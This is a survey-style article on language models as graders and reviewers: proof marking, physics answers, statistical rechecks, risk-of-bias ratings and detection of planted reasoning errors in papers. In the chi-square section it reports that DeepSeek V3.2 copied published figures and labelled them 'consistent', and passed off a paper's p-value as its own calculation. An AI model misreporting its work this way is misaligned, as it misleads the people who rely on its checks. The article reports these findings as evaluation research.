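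These solutions may be unusually hard to mark because much of their text comes from a correct proof. Qwen3.5-27B scored between 0.3 and 0.4 on them but 0.80 on ProofBench, a collection of proofs that language models wrote and experts marked. The spread of marks in the two sets may explain some of this gap. Still, planted errors are evidently not always easier to judge than natural ones.

### Arguing for every possible mark

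Ospanov and colleagues' own system, MABGrader, makes the model consider marks it would not have chosen. The model first writes the strongest defence it can for each mark from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair a defence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

The judge's ratings can vary, so the system has to decide which defences to rate again. After rating each one once, it repeatedly picks the defence with the highest value of

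*m* + 0.25√(2 ln *t*/*n*),

where *m* is the defence's average rating so far, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, *n* is how often the judge has rated it, and *t* is the number of the round. The second term is larger for defences with few ratings, so the system spends most of its effort on promising marks without dismissing the others too early. It stops after 16 rounds.

This raised Gemini 3 Pro's weighted kappa to 0.63, from 0.45 with the most common of 16 ordinary marks, and reduced its average over-marking from 1.4 points to 0.3. Qwen3.5-27B's kappa rose from 0.30 to 0.57. On the flawed cupcake solution, Gemini's defence of a mark of 0 was that applying a valid theorem to a broken set of links earns no marks, and the judge preferred this defence. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.66, slightly below the 0.69 it got from averaging 16 ordinary marks.

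Most of the benefit seems to come from arguing for every mark rather than from the selection rule. Without the rule, Qwen reached 0.56 when it rated each defence five times, for a total of 40 ratings. Using the rule gave about the same result with 16 ratings.

Some of the system's success may also come from favouring lower marks. In the off-by-one case, the judge rated the defences of 5 and 7 equally highly, and the system chose 5 because it was lower. According to the paper's main text, however, the system breaks ties at random. Favouring lower marks would help any generous marker, regardless of the quality of its arguments.

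### Cheaper models as proof checkers

The strongest model in the Olympiad study was cheap, and two other studies from 2026 tested whether checking proofs requires an expensive model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave models a reference solution and compared their decisions with human graders' decisions, counting 6 or 7 points as a pass. On 200 proofs, the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the humans 87.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 85.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. Grading the whole batch cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS and $32.45 with Opus.

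GPT-OSS's 87.5% was the best of four runs, which averaged 85.1%. A grader that failed every proof would have scored 71.5%. Even so, the expensive models had no clear advantage in judging pass or fail. They were somewhat better at ranking the proofs, with rank correlations with the human marks of 0.70 to 0.72, against 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap models.

Naik and colleagues gave models no reference solution and found a larger gap between smaller and frontier models. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also up to 25% less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row. They accepted flawed proofs more often than the frontier models, by an average of 13.3 percentage points, but the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs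 differed by an average of 1.1 points.

Grayzel thinks the reference solution explains the difference, because it saves the judge from working out the mathematics. This is plausible, and the strongest models in the Olympiad study also did better with a reference. But the two studies had only two models in common, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Naik and colleagues also counted only scores of 7 points as correct in their main analysis of two of their three collections. Grayzel withheld the problem-specific marking schemes, which may have kept the cheap models from awarding points item by item.

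Both studies found that combining several judgements can help cheap models. Naik and colleagues ran a general prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accepted a proof if the model had accepted it in at least 8 of the 12 runs. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench from 75.5% to 85.2%. They also found a prompt that has the model repair the proof, then reject it if the repairs were substantial. This makes use of the models' tendency to fill gaps in proofs.

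Grayzel instead combined three cheap models on 1,000 proofs. A majority vote accepted 91% of the proofs that the humans had passed, but the humans had failed about a quarter of the proofs it accepted. Requiring all three models to agree lowered these figures to 78% and about one in seven. A student might tolerate that error rate in practice feedback, but it is far too high for deciding whether a theorem is true.

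### University physics problems

In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Navaz and colleagues (2026) at University College London tested how well models solve and mark university physics problems. Their first set had 30 questions on mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. In late 2024, GPT-4o scored 55.7% on electromagnetism. A year later, ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro had nearly perfect scores on an 18-question subset. Newer models could also interpret the diagrams in a separate set of problems.

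The newer models also graded more like the human graders and were much less generous than the earlier models. They were reliable on fully correct handwritten solutions but, although they could solve nearly every problem, still had trouble giving partial credit for flawed or incomplete ones. The researchers had written common student misconceptions into some of the handwritten answers, so the test included the cases where teachers most need careful grading.

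Differing conventions may be part of the difficulty. Many physics mark schemes deduct a point for an early slip, such as a lost factor of 2, but give credit for later work that correctly follows from the wrong value. In the cupcake proof, the early mistake made the later steps worthless. A model has to judge whether the work after a mistake still deserves credit, and the mark scheme may not cover this.

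In the trials, the models marked so unreliably without a mark scheme that the researchers dropped this condition. When they submitted three solutions together, the quality of the first seemed to influence the marks for the others, so they later submitted each one separately. Giving the models images of handwritten work worked better than converting it to text, especially for force diagrams. The Montevideo group had found the opposite for typed lab reports.

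### Proofs without an answer key

New research has no reference solution or marking scheme. For *LemmaBench*, Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat (2026) collected lemmas (intermediate results used to prove a theorem) from newly posted papers. A model added the definitions each lemma needed, and other models then tried to prove the lemma.

In the September 2025 round, three models judged their own proofs, and mathematicians reviewed 44 of the proofs that the models had accepted. The mathematicians confirmed 83% of those by GPT-5, 80% by DeepSeek-R1 and 67% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. With only 10 to 20 proofs per model, each percentage could easily be wrong by 20 points. The percentages also don't measure how many correct proofs the models rejected.

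In the April 2026 round, three models judged their own and one another's proofs. Each row of the table shows how many of one model's proofs the three judges accepted.

| Author of the proofs | Number of proofs | Accepted by GPT-5.5 | Accepted by Gemini 3.1 | Accepted by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 49 | 79 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 120 | 37 | 83 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 110 | 30 | 57 | 45 |

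GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 disagreed about at least 30 of GPT-5.5's own proofs, so at least one of them was wrong each time. Each also rated itself the best prover. Peyronnet and colleagues report GPT-5.5's verdicts because it was the strictest judge, but a strict judge isn't necessarily right. No experts reviewed the 2026 proofs, and the team expected the judges to be at least as reliable as before. They may be, but a better prover can also write wrong proofs whose errors are harder to find.

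### Trying to prove false statements

A false theorem has no valid proof, so researchers can mark any claimed proof of one as wrong without checking the argument. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) use this idea in BrokenArXiv, where they ask models to prove statements that recent papers have refuted. One such statement is that, in some nonabelian group with an odd number of elements, two randomly chosen elements commute with probability exactly 1/17.

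A model gets 0 points for claiming to have proved a statement, 1 for silently changing the statement into one it can prove, 2 for admitting that it changed the statement or could not prove it, and 3 for saying that the statement is false. A model that always gave up would therefore score 66.7%. Another model assigns the points. It agreed with a human on 95 of 100 sampled replies.

The table compares the September 2026 results with those of two related tests, one on research questions with a definite answer and one on formal proofs.

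| Model | Definite answers | False statements | Formal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5% | 82.7% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 76.7% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.7% | 49.7% | 39.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.2% | 63.5% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 45.3% | 49.7% | Not tested |

Gemini 4 Argon answered more of the research questions correctly than Claude Opus 5.5, but on false statements it did worse than a model that always gives up. The flawed mechanics problems had shown a similar mismatch.

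The best models now rarely claim to have proved a false statement. GPT-6 Astra never did so in its 168 replies to the August questions. It identified the statement as false in 77 replies and said it could not find a proof in the other 91. This makes its own proofs more trustworthy, but BrokenArXiv does not test whether a model can find the mistake in someone else's argument.

### A flaw in a cryptography paper

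*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, a 2026 collection of case studies from Google, describes a model doing this. Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev had posted a preprint claiming to build SNARGs for a very wide class of problems from a standard cryptographic assumption, which researchers had long hoped to do. SNARGs are very short proofs that a computer can check without exchanging messages with the prover.

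The researchers asked a Gemini model to review the preprint, criticise its own findings and revise them. The model found that a definition required perfect consistency, but the construction achieved only statistical consistency. Perfect consistency holds for every choice of random numbers, while statistical consistency may fail for a tiny fraction of them. Such rare failures are harmless in many arguments, but not in one that relies on there being no exceptions. Independent specialists confirmed the problem, and the authors acknowledged it.

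This is a single success that Google chose to publish, so it doesn't show how often such reviews are right. The specialists' confirmation was essential, since models also raise many false objections to sound mathematics. But the objection, like the Paper Assistant Tool's counterexample, was easy to check, because it pointed to two inconsistent passages.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

A formal proof can be checked without trusting a judge's reading of the argument. The writer expresses the statement and every step in a precise language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. The check fails if there is a gap or an index is off by one, even if the proof names the right theorem. Checking in Lean would have prevented the disagreement between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 about 30 proofs.

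Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the author intended. If someone formalised the cupcake problem but required each person to receive a total of at least 0 instead of at least 1, Lean would accept a trivial proof. For their test of formal proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues therefore had a person experienced in Lean compare each formal statement with the original claim. They also used software that prevents a model from changing the meaning of the statement it was asked to prove.

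Failing to formalise a written proof doesn't show that the proof is wrong, because the translation can be very hard. Dekoninck and colleagues kept only statements whose proofs a model could reasonably be expected to formalise, since models otherwise scored close to zero. Even then, the best model in their table formally proved fewer than half of the statements. Some specialised systems cost more than $50 per problem.

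Formal checking also cannot replace a teacher's grading. It gives no partial credit, so it cannot distinguish a proof worth 5 points from one worth 2. In physics, it can confirm that the formula for a pendulum's period follows from the assumption of small swings, but not that the student kept the swings small.

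## Checking statistics and uncertainty in published studies

A reader can recalculate some of the statistics in a published study from the numbers printed in the paper. Other statistical questions depend on the study's design and what it measured, and competent statisticians may disagree about the answers. In a small test on medical papers, a language model with detailed instructions found most of the wrong results that could be recalculated. When models rated the risk of bias in clinical trials, they agreed poorly with human raters, who also agreed poorly with one another. There are few direct tests, and most of the risk-of-bias studies used models from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

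### Two recomputations

Suppose a psychology paper compares two groups of 15 people and reports *t*(28) = 2.20, *p* = 0.01. The *t* value is the difference between the two means divided by its standard error. The 28 is the degrees of freedom, here the 30 people minus the two means. The *p*-value is the probability of getting a *t* at least this far from zero, in either direction, if there were no real difference. Here it is about 0.036, while a *p* of 0.01 corresponds to a *t* of about 2.76. Testing for a difference in only one direction, as some researchers do, would give 0.018, which doesn't match either, so at least one of the printed numbers is wrong.

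A free program called statcheck searches a paper for results in the standard format of psychology journals, recalculates each *p*-value and reports any mismatch.

A reported mean can also be impossible. If 20 people answer a question in whole numbers and the paper gives their mean as 3.47, their answers would have to add up to about 3.47 × 20 = 69.4. But the total must be a whole number, and the nearest ones, 69 and 70, give means of 3.45 and 3.50. This check is called GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means). With 20 people, only one in five two-decimal means is possible, so GRIM would catch about 80% of means with random decimals. With 100 people or more, every two-decimal mean is possible, so the check is useless.

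Fixed rules like these give the same answer every time, but they can't interpret a paper. In *Potential and limitations of a large language model in the statistical review*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that statcheck depends heavily on how authors format their results. Legitimate choices can also look like mistakes. Manusights, which sells manuscript checks, doesn't recalculate a *p*-value if the authors report correcting it for multiple comparisons, because the right calculation depends on what they corrected for. GRIM works only if the answers were whole numbers, and someone has to read the text to find that out.

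### What arithmetic can't settle

A *p*-value can be calculated correctly from a test that doesn't suit the data. Suppose 1 of 12 patients on a new drug has complications, compared with 6 of 12 on the old one. A chi-square test compares these counts with those expected if the drugs were equally safe, which would be 3.5 patients with complications in each group. It gives χ² = 5.04 and *p* = 0.025, and statcheck would find no error. But the test is unreliable when expected counts are small, and a common rule is to use Fisher's exact test instead if more than a fifth of them are below 5. Two of the four are below 5 here, and Fisher's test gives *p* = 0.07, so the difference is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

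Authors also confuse the standard deviation of individual results with the standard error of their mean. Suppose 25 people rate something in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a paper reports a mean of 5.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Those numbers are possible only if about 20 people answered 5 and the rest answered 6. If the 0.4 is really a standard error, the standard deviation is about 2, which is much more believable.

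Reading error bars requires the same information. If two means from large samples differ by 3 and each has a standard error of 1, their 95% confidence intervals will overlap. Yet the difference is 3/√2 ≈ 2.1 times its standard error, which gives *p* ≈ 0.03. A reviewer who took the overlap as proof that the groups didn't differ would be wrong.

Checking for missing controls and judging causal claims depend even more on understanding the study's design, because the printed numbers can be correct even when they don't support the conclusion. If patients improve after a treatment and the study has no untreated group, they might have recovered anyway. If coffee drinkers have more heart disease, it may be because more of them smoke.

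Zubeldia and colleagues left missing controls and interpretive judgement out of their test because these are hard to quantify and generally lack a clear right answer. There also seems to be no published test of whether models notice a standard error labelled as a standard deviation, although researchers could plant that error as easily as a wrong *p*-value.

### Rechecking chi-square tests

Dong and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek V3.2 could check chi-square results in medical papers. They wrote a prompt with the formulas, the rules for choosing a test, and instructions to work through each table step by step. They refined the prompt on 20 papers, then tested it on 20 others and compared the model's results with a senior statistician's.

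| What the model checked | Results checked | Authors' errors | Errors found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of test | 148 | 26 | 25 | 0 |
| χ² value | 97 | 23 | 21 | 3 |
| *p*-value | 97 | 17 | 15 | 1 |

These rates are high, but they exclude the paper that DeepSeek had the most trouble with. That paper contained 33 results, nearly a fifth of the 181 in the set, in tables that ran over several pages. In some runs, DeepSeek failed to extract the data. It also recalculated results as instructed at first, but then began copying the published numbers and marking them "consistent", so anyone who saw only those entries would have thought it had checked them.

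Another paper had only one of its 12 pairs of results right, and the model's omissions and errors were concentrated in its check of that paper. Dong and colleagues suspect that the model relied too much on the printed numbers. If so, it would be least reliable on the papers that most need checking. They suggest testing this by removing those numbers, but have not yet done so.

Using ordinary software for the arithmetic would probably prevent some of these failures. When the researchers first asked DeepSeek to carry out Fisher's exact test on large tables, it didn't complete the calculation and reported the *p*-value from the paper it was checking as its own. They changed the prompt so that the model only identified where the test was needed, and a person did the calculation with statistical software. They also stopped asking whether a different test would suit ordered categories, such as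 stages of a disease, because the model's advice was highly unstable even though it could recognize that the categories were ordered.

DeepSeek took a median of 407 seconds per paper, about as long as a manual review (374 seconds). Dong and colleagues recommend using such a model only under close human supervision, but supervision may not be enough. In *AI assisted teams outperform AI led teams but not human only team* (2026), teams checked published social science research. AI assistance gave no measurable advantage and was associated with finding fewer major errors. AI working alone reproduced 37% of the results.

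### Choosing an analysis

To judge someone else's choice of test, a model has to know which analysis a claim requires. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, asked 15 models questions about scientific data, most of it synthetic. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 95% of the descriptive questions, which mainly required summarising the data. It correctly answered only 67% of the inferential questions, which ask whether a sample supports a broader claim, such as a significant correlation between two variables. Across the inferential answers, the models chose or applied the wrong method in 23% of those in which that error was possible. They drew unsupported conclusions, mostly by misjudging significance, in 10%, a higher rate than for any other kind of question.

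These scores may partly reflect whether a model knows which procedure the benchmark expects. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 3.5% on the inferential questions. After training on other questions from the same benchmark, it scored up to 66%, almost as much as GPT-5.4, but the training probably didn't make it nearly as good at statistics in general. *Fisher-R1* (2026) also reports subtle errors by AI agents on well-defined hypothesis tests. Both results come from models doing analyses, so they are only indirect evidence of how well models would check them.

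### Missing information

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers, using a list of 62 error types that covers statistics, measurement and causal inference. The first set of errors was too easy for the models, so Litvak made harder ones by deleting text. One deletion removed a statistical transformation needed for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies. Another removed the explanation of how the researchers calculated their main outcome.

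GPT-5.5 found 71 of the errors, Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 42. Together, the general models, including older ones, found 91, and two commercial reviewing services added only two more. One service, Refine.ink, was among the best at finding statistical errors but among the worst on causal inference. It cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the details of preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before the study, and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out *p*-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting those that come out significant. If there is no real effect, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one *p*-value below 0.05 (1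 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), and that *p*-value would pass statcheck.

A missing statement is weaker evidence of a problem than a wrong number, since honest authors leave things out too. GPT-5.5 already raised 512 flags, about 51 per paper, and a model that flagged every omission would raise more. Nobody checked how many of the 512 were right. Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors and the automatic grading, so the detection rates are approximate.

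Combining models may help less when the task is to name a study's general limitations. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with experts on papers about microbes and cancer. Most of the models' ratings of evidence strength were within one level of the experts' consensus. But the models tended to emphasise the same limitations as one another, whereas the experts generally named different, complementary ones. On this task, a second expert would probably add more than a second model.

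### Risk of bias in clinical trials

Medical researchers have a standard way of making some of these judgements. When they combine randomised trials in a systematic review, they rate each trial's risk of bias, often with a tool from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes such reviews. The current version, RoB 2, has 22 questions in five areas: the random assignment of patients, departures from the planned treatment, missing outcome data, the measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. The answers lead to an overall rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. If a trial assigned 120 patients but has results for only 96, the rater has to calculate that 20% are missing and judge whether this could have changed the trial's result.

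Three studies compared models' risk-of-bias ratings of trials with those in published reviews. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3 on 100 trials with RoB 2 and on another 100 with its predecessor, RoB 1. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) tested o3 on 50 trials, which a panel of three people also rated without seeing the published ratings. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Evaluation of Risk-of-Bias* (Nagao and Kawakita, 2026) tested GPT-5 and two older models on 180 trials.

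| Study | Tool | Model | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyrhi and colleagues | RoB 1 | Four models | 0.27–0.39 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | RoB 2 | Four models | 0.06–0.13 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | RoB 2 | o3 | 0.14 with published ratings, 0.23 with the panel |
| Nagao and Kawakita | RoB 2 | GPT-5 | 0.36–0.40 |

The figures from Gandhi and colleagues give partial credit for near misses, so they are not strictly comparable with those from Nyrhi and colleagues.

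Most of these values are low, but so is agreement between people. According to Nyrhi and colleagues, trained human raters typically reach a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.20 with RoB 2. In the study by Gandhi and colleagues, the published reviews and the new panel reached 0.36 and gave the same overall rating to 54% of the trials, compared with 46% for the panel and o3. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) also found significant differences between Cochrane's ratings and those of three experienced reviewers. A model's kappa alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the model or the human rater was right.

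When the models disagreed with human reviewers, they mostly gave harsher ratings. o3 rated 17 of Gandhi and colleagues' 50 trials as high-risk, compared with 11 for the panel and 6 for the published reviews. o3 and the published reviews each missed 6 of the panel's 11 high-risk trials, but o3 rated 12 other trials as high-risk and the reviews only one. The panel and the published reviews both rated one trial as low-risk in all five areas, while o3 rated it high-risk in four of them. With RoB 2, the models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested also gave harsher ratings than the published reviews.

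The prompt may explain part of this. Gandhi and colleagues told o3 to judge only what each paper reported, while the panel looked up trial registrations, which can show whether the trial's researchers changed their plans. Nyrhi and colleagues' models failed to retrieve public trial protocols even when asked to. But when Nyrhi and colleagues filled in the human ratings for selective reporting wherever a protocol was missing, overall agreement hardly improved, so the models must have been too strict in other areas.

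Older models were also too cautious. *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared four of them with human raters on 245 trials in child health. The models often answered "no information" when the paper contained the answer. They did well on questions about random assignment, which the text is more likely to answer directly, but had mixed results in areas where they might have to calculate how many patients had dropped out.

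A simpler rating tool might improve agreement, but the evidence so far is limited. *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on nine trials using a new tool called ROBUST-RCT. The models' agreement with the consensus of three medical students ranged from 0.46 to 0.69 on AC2, which corrects for chance differently from kappa and can be much higher when most ratings fall into one category. On Nyrhi and colleagues' RoB 2 trials, for example, Gemini's ratings had a kappa of 0.13 and an AC2 of 0.45.

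Newer models probably do better. GPT-5 gave the same overall rating as the published reviews for 60 to 62% of Nagao and Kawakita's trials, compared with 45% for GPT-4o and 43% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But on selective reporting, all three models agreed with the human ratings only about half the time. These studies don't include models from late 2026, partly because publication is slow. For example, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) was published in September 2026, but the study finished running in February 2025.

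The most favourable recent result is in *The Systematic Assessment of GPT 5 versus Expert reviewers (SAGE) study* (Pietrancosta, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the GPT-5 Pro series rated risk of bias with 83% accuracy and outperformed humans. But the reference ratings combined human and GPT judgements, which could favour GPT. In a fairer test, people would settle the reference ratings before seeing any model's answers.

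## Judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion

Every statistic in a paper can be correct and still fail to support the conclusion. The student who concluded that mass makes no difference, for example, had timed pendulums of only a single mass. A review with conceptual depth tests whether the results support the claim. A review that only praises the method, summarises the results and calls the conclusion interesting does not test this, much like the superficial comments on the Montevideo lab reports.

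In a 2025 test, breaking the link between a paper's evidence and its conclusion made no measurable difference to models' reviews. Later systems caught between a quarter and two-thirds of such errors, depending on the system and the test, and one detected many more than it reported.

### Breaking the logic of a paper

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, treat a paper as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support a finding claimed as the paper's contribution. They used GPT-4o-mini to break one link at a time in 133 accepted papers from AI conferences.

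| What changed | How | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Turns a correlation into a cause, reverses cause and effect, or drops a condition | A speech model that beat text-only systems and earlier speech models now beats "all existing models". |
| Conclusion | Adds a result that the experiments did not produce | A paper that reported a 5% gain in accuracy now also claims a gain of 7%. |
| Result | Reverses or weakens a result that a conclusion depends on | ChatGPT's consistency score in a table falls from 0.907 to 0.807. |

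The paper in the second example proposes hiding some of the reasoning steps when training a model on mathematics solutions. It reports a 5% gain on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The altered version adds a claim of "an even greater improvement of 7%". Both numbers are plausible and the sentence reads well, so a reviewer will catch the error only by looking for the experiment behind the 7%, which doesn't exist.

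Dycke and Gurevych compared reviews of the original and altered papers on three measures: how many aspects of the research logic the review discussed, the share of its statements that were positive, and the overall score. Suppose a review of the original paper makes 12 statements, 6 of them positive. If the reviewer notices the missing experiment in the altered paper and adds one criticism, the positive share falls from 50% to 46%, and the score should fall too. Dycke and Gurevych did not check whether each review mentioned the error.

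Reviews also change for unrelated reasons, so the researchers made 540 control copies with harmless edits, such as British spelling or a different layout, to compare with the 391 broken ones. None of the 12 reviewing systems reacted significantly more to broken logic than to harmless edits on any measure. The systems included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 with simple prompts, and smaller models that other researchers had trained on peer reviews. The difference in reaction to the two kinds of edit, averaged over the three measures, was at most 0.13 standard deviations. The difference was 1.70 for an artificial reviewer that always reported the error and lowered the score.

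The artificial reviewer shows that the test can detect a perfect reviewer, but the test might miss one that catches only one error in five. Such a reviewer would add a relevant criticism to only one review in five, and that difference could be hidden by the changes that harmless edits alone caused in the reviews. Depending on the system, only 27 to 57% of the distinct points raised about an original paper or its harmlessly edited copy were raised about both. The result is therefore good evidence that broken logic had little effect on the overall verdict, but weaker evidence that the models never noticed it.

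The edits were also small, averaging fewer than three passages per paper. Dycke and Gurevych argue that a system that fails this test will also fail on real papers. That seems too strong, because a real overclaim may appear in the abstract, the discussion and even the title.

One plausible explanation for the higher detection rates in some other tests is that a model can spot a mistake in a well-known formula by recalling the correct version. It can't rely on recall to check whether a new paper contains an experiment with a 7% gain.

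### A retest on the same papers

*ProReviewer* reports a more direct test on 115 of these papers, in which an error counted as detected if the review mentioned it among the paper's weaknesses. The ProReviewer system reads one section or table at a time and keeps a log in which it marks each of the paper's claims as unverified, supported, weak or invalid. Each criticism in the final review must cite entries from the log. The system runs on a model with 8 billion parameters. DeepReview used the same model, trained on the same papers, while the three prompted systems used a model about 50 times larger. The table below gives detection rates in %.

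| System | Findings | Results | Conclusions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | 24 | 29 | 27 | 27 |
| AI-Scientist-v2, prompted | 9 | 26 | 27 | 21 |
| TreeReview, prompted | 10 | 20 | 26 | 19 |
| AgentReview, prompted | 10 | 16 | 20 | 15 |
| DeepReview, trained | 3 | 2 | 9 | 5 |

ProReviewer's lead over the best prompted system comes almost entirely from altered findings. If each system reviewed 115 papers once, ProReviewer caught about 31 errors and the prompted system about 24, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers later sampled 150 missed errors, more than 115 papers with one error each could supply, so they may have used several versions or reviews of each paper, which would make the comparison somewhat more reliable. The results also include only detection rates, not precision.

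### Errors in the notes but not in the review

The 150 missed errors, 50 of each type, had different causes. In about half of the missed errors involving altered results, the system did not check the changed value against the relevant table or figure. In one paper, a changed table entry meant that the new method no longer beat an older one, but the system still recorded the claimed improvement as supported.

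The hardest altered findings to catch were the 12 that reversed cause and effect. The reviews mentioned only 3 of them, and vaguely. "A causes B" and "B causes A" can both sound reasonable, so a reviewer has to work out from the experiment which variable the researchers changed. If they varied the amount of training data and measured accuracy, they can show that data affects accuracy but not the reverse.

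In 44% of the cases where ProReviewer's final review missed an altered conclusion, the log contained the inconsistency, but the review listed other weaknesses instead. In one case, the log marked a claim as weak because it overstated the results, while the review listed only missing comparisons and too few tests of the system's individual parts. If the sample is representative, ProReviewer detected about 59% of the altered conclusions (the 27% it reported plus 44% of the remaining 73%) and reported fewer than half of those. A reader with access to the log could find some of the unreported ones.

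However, two experts checked 172 log entries that reviews had cited and found that 12.8% misrepresented the paper. Often the system had read a number from the wrong row or column of a table. In other entries it drew a conclusion that the evidence did not support, which is the kind of error it was supposed to catch. For example, one paper reported that removing 90% of a model's parameters reduced the computation by only 38%. The system wrote that the paper attributed this to the parts of the model that the method leaves untouched, but the passage it cited did not establish that explanation. The final review then used the explanation to criticise the paper.

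### Asking about the argument separately

The AAAI conference's review system did better in a test by Biswas and colleagues, although the errors were different. They had a language model plant 783 errors in papers from the 2025 conference, one per copy. The system ran on GPT-5 and used separate prompts, including a "story" prompt that covers the problem, the claimed contribution and whether the evidence supports it. The table compares a single-prompt review, the output of the stage responsible for each type of error, and the system's final review, leaving out presentation errors.

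| Type of error | Single prompt | Responsible stage | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 53% | 45% |

With a single prompt, the review caught most correctness errors but only about a third of story errors. A separate prompt for the story added 31 percentage points, while one for correctness added only 8. A model asked for a general review apparently checks equations and algorithms more thoroughly than whether the argument holds together, and explicit instructions largely make up for this. The study does not report how often the system raised the same objections to unaltered papers.

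The system also found some significance errors but left them out of its final review, as ProReviewer did with conclusions. Some of these omissions may have been sensible. Two people who inspected a sample of the planted errors agreed that 5 of 6 story errors were serious enough for a reviewer to raise, but only 3 of 7 significance errors were.

### Reading the paper before reviewing it

Researchers at Sakana AI tried to improve detection by having the system understand the paper before criticising it. Their system, described in *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), goes through the manuscript several times, in more depth each time. Separate agents read the main text and the appendix, and another agent writes the review from what they have gathered.

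To test such systems, Teo and colleagues planted 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 conference papers. At first they had GPT-4.1 contradict randomly chosen sentences, but some of the errors overturned a claim in the abstract while others changed a trivial detail of the set-up. They therefore had a model map each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods, and measured how many links separated each error from a main claim. The distances ranged from 0, for a contradiction of a main claim itself, to 8. The reviewing systems found fewer contradictions at greater distances from a main claim, which is better than the reverse for a reviewer with limited space.

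Teo and colleagues report that their system detected contradictions well, but they attribute the improvement to both the underlying model and the design, so close reading accounts for only part of it. The experiments in *ProReviewer* better isolate the effect of a similar idea. When the same small model kept its log but wrote the review in a single pass, without choosing what to inspect next, its average rating fell from 0.57 to 0.44 out of 1. However, language models gave these ratings, for qualities such as technical depth, and ProReviewer's training had rewarded some of the same qualities. The comparison also did not measure how well the reviews detected errors.

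The Sakana test probably measures detection fairly well. OpenAI's o3 judged whether each review had found the contradiction. It almost never credited a review of an unaltered paper with finding one, and it recognised 87% of the system's real detections, so the reported rates are more likely too low than too high. However, people who read 50 of the contradictions found that 34% did not flow naturally from the surrounding sentences, which could make them easier to spot. A contradiction is also easier to recognise than an unsupported conclusion, because the paper contains both conflicting statements, while spotting an unsupported conclusion requires the reviewer to notice that something is missing.

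### Counting references to figures and equations

The number of times a review refers to specific parts of a paper is a convenient measure of its depth, but may not be a reliable one. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, counted such references in human reviews of 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS and in reviews of the same papers by five models. They also had a language model decide whether each review engaged with the mathematics, meaning it discussed a particular equation or formal result. The third column below is calculated from the average number of references and average review length.

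| Reviewer | References per review | References per 1,000 words | Reviews engaging with mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.26 | 4.2 | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 2.47 | 1.7 | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.96 | 4.4 | 69% |
| OpenReviewer | 2.77 | 4.1 | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74 | 0.8 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 1.3 | 29% |

GPT-5 engaged with the mathematics much more often than human reviewers did, including in about two-thirds of the cases where the human reviewer had not. Its reviews referred to specific parts of the paper about as many times as human reviews did, but were nearly three times as long. The count combines references to figures, tables, sections, equations, theorems and page numbers, so it does not show how often GPT-5 or the human reviewers discussed a figure or table.

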